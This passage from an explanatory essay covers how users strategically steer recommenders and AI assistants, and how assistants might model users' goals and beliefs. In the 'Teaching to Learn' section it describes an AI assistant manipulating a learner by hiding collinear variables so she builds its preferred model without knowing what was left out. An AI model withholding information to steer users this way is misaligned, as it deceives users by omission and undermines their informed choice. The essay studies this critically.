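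Those who expected personal recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who did not, skipped more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each one. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to send the algorithm more information. The promise of recommendations also had a larger effect on people who often used music services (4.7 extra ratings), who have more to gain from good recommendations, than on those who rarely did (1.5). People over 35 also adapted, more clearly than the researchers had expected.

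One result fits the strategic account less well. If people were planning ahead, the description of the algorithm should have mattered most to those who would receive recommendations, but the researchers found no sign of this. They suggest that people already believed from experience that "likes" count for most, and so pressed the buttons more regardless of the description.

The experiment also counted responses without checking whether they were sincere. Someone who rates more songs because the ratings now matter may still rate each one honestly. That is strategic in Cen and colleagues' sense, but it isn't steering as the Aalto group use the word.

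The survey afterwards did find clear cases of steering. One participant hated the Blink-182 song the player chose but pressed "like" anyway, out of love for the band and for punk, and explained, "Sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". The viewer does almost exactly the same with the dull science-fiction film. Another participant "likes" things on YouTube that they dislike, and vice versa, so that the site cannot pigeonhole them.

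The share of people who steer is much less certain than the examples. The figure of nearly half comes from ChatGPT, which sorted the written replies in ten separate sessions and put an average of 47% in the strategic group, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question included examples of steering, which may have prompted some people to recall or imagine doing it. Cen and colleagues call for field studies on real platforms and note that nobody has established whether strategic users of these platforms get better recommendations.

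Most of what researchers know about real platforms comes from interviews and surveys. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a paper on how people give feedback to recommenders, describes earlier research on TikTok users who chose whom to follow and what to share to make their feeds match their identities. Some also wanted to change what other people saw, because they believed the platform was suppressing posts by marginalised groups.

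Readers on TikTok have organised to do this for marginalised authors. Fedorova and colleagues simulated such a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where people record the books they read. They trained a recommender on the real records and then on altered ones, in which 80% of the readers who mainly liked the most popular books also added a niche title. Training on the altered records greatly improved recommendations for the readers who really wanted the niche books and hardly changed overall accuracy. Clicks that misrepresent one person's taste can therefore still help the system serve someone else.

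People also adapt to what they think an AI values when it assesses them. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found that candidates for jobs and educational programmes presented themselves as more analytical when they expected an AI to assess them, because they believed that AI particularly values analytical qualities. These candidates acted on a theory of the AI's mind, although they wanted a favourable assessment rather than better recommendations.

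Simulating real individuals with language models may be a poor substitute for studying how people steer learning systems, even if it costs less. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and compared its predictions with the same people's responses in 19 new studies. The correlation averaged about 0.20. The simulated people were also too rational, which matters especially for experiments on steering because they have to measure how far real users plan ahead.

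In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo (2026) studied a field experiment on a short-video platform, where a campaign of sleep reminders was meant to reduce late-night viewing. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended. According to Luo, the campaign revealed a demand for the content it promoted that ordinary use had not revealed, and the algorithm learned from this and adjusted its later recommendations. The experiment shows that a live platform can respond to changes in what people do, which steering requires, but it is not evidence of steering itself because the viewers were not trying to teach the system anything.

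## What follows for AI assistants

If some users steer and others answer sincerely, the designer of an assistant has to decide what the system should assume about its user. The main options are the four levels of user model that Çelikok and colleagues distinguish.

| Level | What the system assumes about the user | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed | She behaves as the designers specified in advance | A simulated user trained beforehand to pursue one known goal |
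| 2. Learned but passive | She has tastes that the system can learn, and she only reacts | A film recommender that builds a profile from ratings |
| 3. Planning with a static system | She pursues a goal, using a system that stays the same | Inverse reinforcement learning from a person's actions |
| 4. Planning with an adaptive system | She pursues a goal and expects her answers to change the system | The Aalto group's teacher-aware bandit |

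The group had already built a level 3 model in 2018, for a system that asks an expert for knowledge to improve its predictions. The expert learns from the exchange, so her later answers mix her prior knowledge with what she has just learned. The model works backwards from her answers, accounting for her learning, to recover her prior knowledge.

Level 4 adds something only if the system adapts during use. Level 3 can describe a person who plans her clicks through a fixed menu. But if the menu rearranges itself in response to her clicks, she may choose them with that in mind, which only level 4 can represent.

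### Two agents, each with a model of the other

Çelikok and colleagues argue that people and AI do not understand each other, and that each needs a model of the other to solve this. They therefore want designers to treat human-AI interaction as a problem with two agents, instead of assuming that the user sees the system as a tool.

Part of their case is that an observer can infer a person's goal from her actions only by knowing how she plans. When she uses an adaptive system, her plans depend on what she expects it to do, so a model of her that leaves out the system can get her goal wrong, as with the "like" for the dull film.

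The paper also draws an analogy with human teams, citing studies in which members' skill at judging one another's mental states strongly predicted how well the team did. Kaski and colleagues say only that they believe these results carry over to AI.

### Why predictability affects learning

A designer can program a system to model its user, but the user has to work out for herself how the system will behave. Peltola and colleagues conclude that a system's predictability affects its statistical performance as well as the user's experience, because a person can teach a learner efficiently only if she can anticipate what it will do.

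The more a learner infers from each answer, the more it is misled when the user misjudges it, as the two-arm example shows. If a user who prefers arm 1 has no idea what her answers do, "yes" and "no" are worth the same to her, and the planning model predicts that she will give each answer half the time. If she has the effect backwards and thinks "yes" means "I've seen enough of this", then at β = 20 she will say "no" to her favourite arm 98% of the time. A plain bandit would take that "no" as only weak evidence for arm 2, but a teacher-aware learner would take it as evidence favouring arm 2 by 55 to 1.

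In the 2018 version of their paper, Peltola and colleagues saw a trade-off between powerful black-box methods and more predictable ones. A black-box method might learn more from honest answers but do worse with people who try to steer it, because they cannot predict what effect their answers will have. The group's main experiments did not vary how predictable the system was, so the support for this comes mostly from their model. In the pilot by Colella and colleagues, people steered much less well when they could not see the optimiser's estimate, which also suggests that predictability matters.

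Making a learner teacher-aware changes how it behaves, so a user who has learned to predict a plain bandit may find the teacher-aware one harder to predict.

### When the user means what she says

The main objection to the Aalto approach is that a system can misjudge what people want if it looks for strategy in sincere answers. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human*, distinguish a literal person, who simply pursues her goal, from a pedagogic person, who acts so as to show the robot what the goal is. They compare a literal robot, which assumes that people are literal, with a pedagogic robot, which assumes that people are teaching it, and ask which robot makes the worse mistake when its assumption is wrong.

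In their example, a robot watches someone walk in order to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and the person takes the pavement. A robot that assumes the person is literal puts the odds at 2 to 1 that grass is forbidden, while one that assumes the person is pedagogic is certain that grass is forbidden. If the person is actually literal, the second robot may well be wrong.

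Milli and Dragan prove that, whenever human and robot share a payoff, the pairs rank as follows, from best to worst:

1. pedagogic robot, pedagogic person
2. literal robot, pedagogic person
3. literal robot, literal person
4. pedagogic robot, literal person

A pedagogic person and a pedagogic robot do at least as well together as a pedagogic person and a literal robot, because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person. A pedagogic person and a literal robot do at least as well as a literal person and a literal robot, because the pedagogic person has adjusted her behaviour to suit a literal robot. A literal person and a literal robot do at least as well as a literal person and a pedagogic robot, because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person.

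The Aalto simulations produced the same order. The proof assumes that a person who tries to teach does no worse with a literal robot than one who doesn't try. That assumption failed in the 2018 simulations with β = 1, where the unreliable planner did worse with a plain bandit than a naive teacher would have.

The ranking shows that the literal robot has the better worst case, but the pedagogic robot can have the better average. Suppose the four payoffs are 10, 5, 4 and 3, and half of all users are pedagogic. The pedagogic robot then averages 6.5 (from 10 and 3) and the literal one 4.5 (from 5 and 4). Which robot to build depends on how many users are pedagogic and how much each mistake about the user lowers the payoff.

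The paper's experimental result is harder to answer. Milli and Dragan reanalysed data from 60 people who moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. The robot started with no idea which of the three colours were dangerous and had to work this out from the person's route. Some participants played only for their own points. Others knew that another person would learn from their route, and earned a bonus based on that learner's score. The pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people playing only for themselves than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach. With the people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot also did slightly worse than the literal robot, but not significantly so.

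One reason is that people who try to teach do not always teach as the model predicts. The pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of the people in the teaching group. When the researchers simulated a population with that mix, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, since the pedagogic robot was still more accurate in the simulation.

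The Aalto group's mixture model learns from a user's answers how far they are steering, but this may not help an assistant infer their goal. Milli and Dragan tried a mixture of the literal and pedagogic models, and it made the robot no more accurate with real people, even though it predicted their behaviour far better. They point out that a model can be better at predicting actions and worse at inferring goals. For example, it may correctly predict a habit that people have whatever their goal, which doesn't help it infer the goal.

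The two sets of results come from different tasks. People in the grid study thought they were teaching another person and had to finish their route before the learner acted. People in the word-guessing study interacted with a program and could see what it asked next. The mixture model beat the plain bandit in that study, though perhaps not because it modelled steering. The Aalto simulations show that the mixture model protects against choosing the wrong teaching pattern. They don't show that it works for people who fit neither pattern, because every simulated teacher followed one of the two in the mixture.

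Milli and Dragan suggest helping people teach instead of making robots more pedagogic, and say that simpler robots may be better if people can teach them more easily. Their proposal is close to the Aalto group's advice about predictability, but would leave out the elaborate user model.

### When the AI is the teacher

The group then reversed the roles in *Teaching to Learn* (Çelikok, Murena and Kaski, 2020), where the AI teaches a person who is building a statistical model. The person wants to predict an outcome from a set of variables, and the AI suggests which ones to include. Some variables are collinear, meaning they carry nearly the same information, and including several of them makes the model hard to interpret. A user who doesn't know this will accept them all.

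The assistant can get a good model out of her by never showing her a second variable from the same group. Çelikok and colleagues call this manipulation, and measure it as

Manip(z, D, θ) = d(Alg_z(D), θ).

Here z is the learner's inner state, including her habits and preferences as a modeller, and Alg_z(D) is the model she would build alone from the full data D. The function d measures how far that model is from θ, the model the assistant guides her towards. If she would have reached the same model unaided, the manipulation is zero.

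They prove that unless a teacher brings the learner to a state where she could find the best model alone, the teacher must either manipulate her or leave her with a worse model than she could have had. A teacher who can change how the learner works may avoid both. In the example, the assistant can explain collinearity, which takes more effort than making a suggestion but also helps the learner with later data sets.

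The tests used simulated learners. When only the current data set counted, the best policy was to hide variables and never explain. Explaining worked best overall when future data sets counted equally. Working alone on new data, learners who understood collinearity had an average penalty of 2.18, compared with 12.34 for those who did not.

The definition of manipulation depends heavily on the teacher being right. An assistant with a mistaken view could persuade the user to share it, and once she reached the mistaken model unaided, the measure of manipulation would be zero. The definition would also count some welcome help as manipulation, such as hiding variables at the request of a user who does not want to learn statistics.

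The paper describes the group's own 2019 method as "manipulative teaching". When a viewer misleads a film recommender to get better films, she benefits. If an assistant plans its suggestions in the same way, the user may never find out what it left out.

### What the user thinks the assistant wants

Çelikok, Murena and Kaski (2023) argue in *Modeling needs user modeling* that people interpret an AI assistant's actions as attempts to reach a goal, just as they interpret one another's. A user who receives a suggestion asks what it is for and accepts it only if it seems to serve her own goal. The assistant therefore needs to anticipate how she will interpret its suggestions as well as how she will try to influence them.

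The paper's main example is drug design. A chemist may not be able to state every property a new molecule should have. An assistant that infers her goal can propose a useful change, but she may reject it if she cannot see why it helps. An assistant that also models her view of its purpose could draw the molecule to make the benefit clear.

Kaski and colleagues renumber the levels to fit. At level 0 the user has no goal, at level 1 she has one, and at level 2 she also understands that the AI has a goal. At level 3 she knows that the AI interprets her actions as goal-directed. They place most current systems, especially recommenders, at level 0.

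Çelikok and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. The assistant sees little data from any one user, and her goals may change as she works. As with the bandit, modelling someone who plans several steps ahead takes heavy computation. The assistant may also be unable to tell some explanations of her behaviour apart. A person who reaches for an object may want it, or may expect the AI to respond by helping with something else. A simpler user model is easier to learn but more likely to be wrong, and they accept that a wrong one makes the assistance "inadequate at best".

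### Kaski's public statements

Kaski has presented this research as a way to spare people from specifying what they want. In *Designing AI that understands humans' goals better*, a December 2019 news item from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), he said that a user whose goals the AI understands "does not need to explain in detail anymore" what they expect. He added that researchers could so far build such systems "only in very simple situations". The word-guessing study, which used 20 words, was one such situation. He said this before the language-model assistants now in wide use existed.

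The slides for Kaski's May 2020 keynote, *Data analysis with humans*, present the user first as a data source and then as an active agent. They summarise the study in which users exaggerated their answers to an optimiser as "People do not just passively give f(x)", where f(x) is the true value.

By 2021 the emphasis had moved to people who do not know exactly what they want. In FCAI's *How modeling user intent could revolutionize what we can do with AI*, Kaski said that AI cannot help users who cannot formulate their goal clearly, and traced the group's interest in the problem to a search-engine project in the early 2010s. In the 2019 paper, the teacher knows her own tastes exactly and plans her answers to convey them. Helping someone who is still working out her goal is harder, because she cannot plan her answers that way.

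Kaski's later statements mostly concern research and development. In June 2025, Tech.eu's *Finland's new AI powerhouse* reported that he had won a European Research Council grant of €2.5 million. Aalto University's *A revolution for R&D with the missing link of machine learning* says the project aims to keep human experts involved when AI works on problems unlike its training data. It says AI needs a theory of mind to be a good team member, which here means understanding scientists' often unspoken objectives. This is narrower than the 2019 idea, which also included the user's beliefs about the AI.

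In a 2026 interview, *ELLIS Institute Finland is launching machine learning fundamentals out of the lab*, Kaski said his priorities for the research institute he directs were a national health model, better R&D and virtual laboratories. He named human-AI interaction as one of several areas for work with companies. The cognitive scientist Andrew Howes leads a related Aalto project that aims to learn a person's preferences, goals and constraints from very little data. The university's description of the project, *RealYou AI will develop the next generation of personalized AI decision assistants*, does not mention what users believe about the assistant.

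### Assistants that model their users' beliefs

Other researchers are now proposing assistants with explicit models of the user's mind. *Mind Modeling* (2026) describes a system that keeps several hypotheses about a user's beliefs, goals, intentions, emotions and knowledge, and revises them as evidence comes in. It allows for more than one explanation of a pattern in the user's behaviour, whereas an ordinary profile would record the pattern as a stable preference. The Aalto mixture model does this on a small scale, with two explanations for each answer the user gives.

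Such a system could track the user's beliefs about how the assistant will behave. Suppose a writer thinks an assistant flatters people, so she asks for "brutal" criticism of her draft when she wants ordinary frankness. She is exaggerating to offset a bias she expects, as the teacher does in the ridge-regression example. An assistant that takes her literally will be too harsh, but one that assumes everyone exaggerates will be too gentle with a writer who means what she says. Her next message may help the assistant tell whether she was exaggerating, for instance if she asks for a milder version after reading the first reply.
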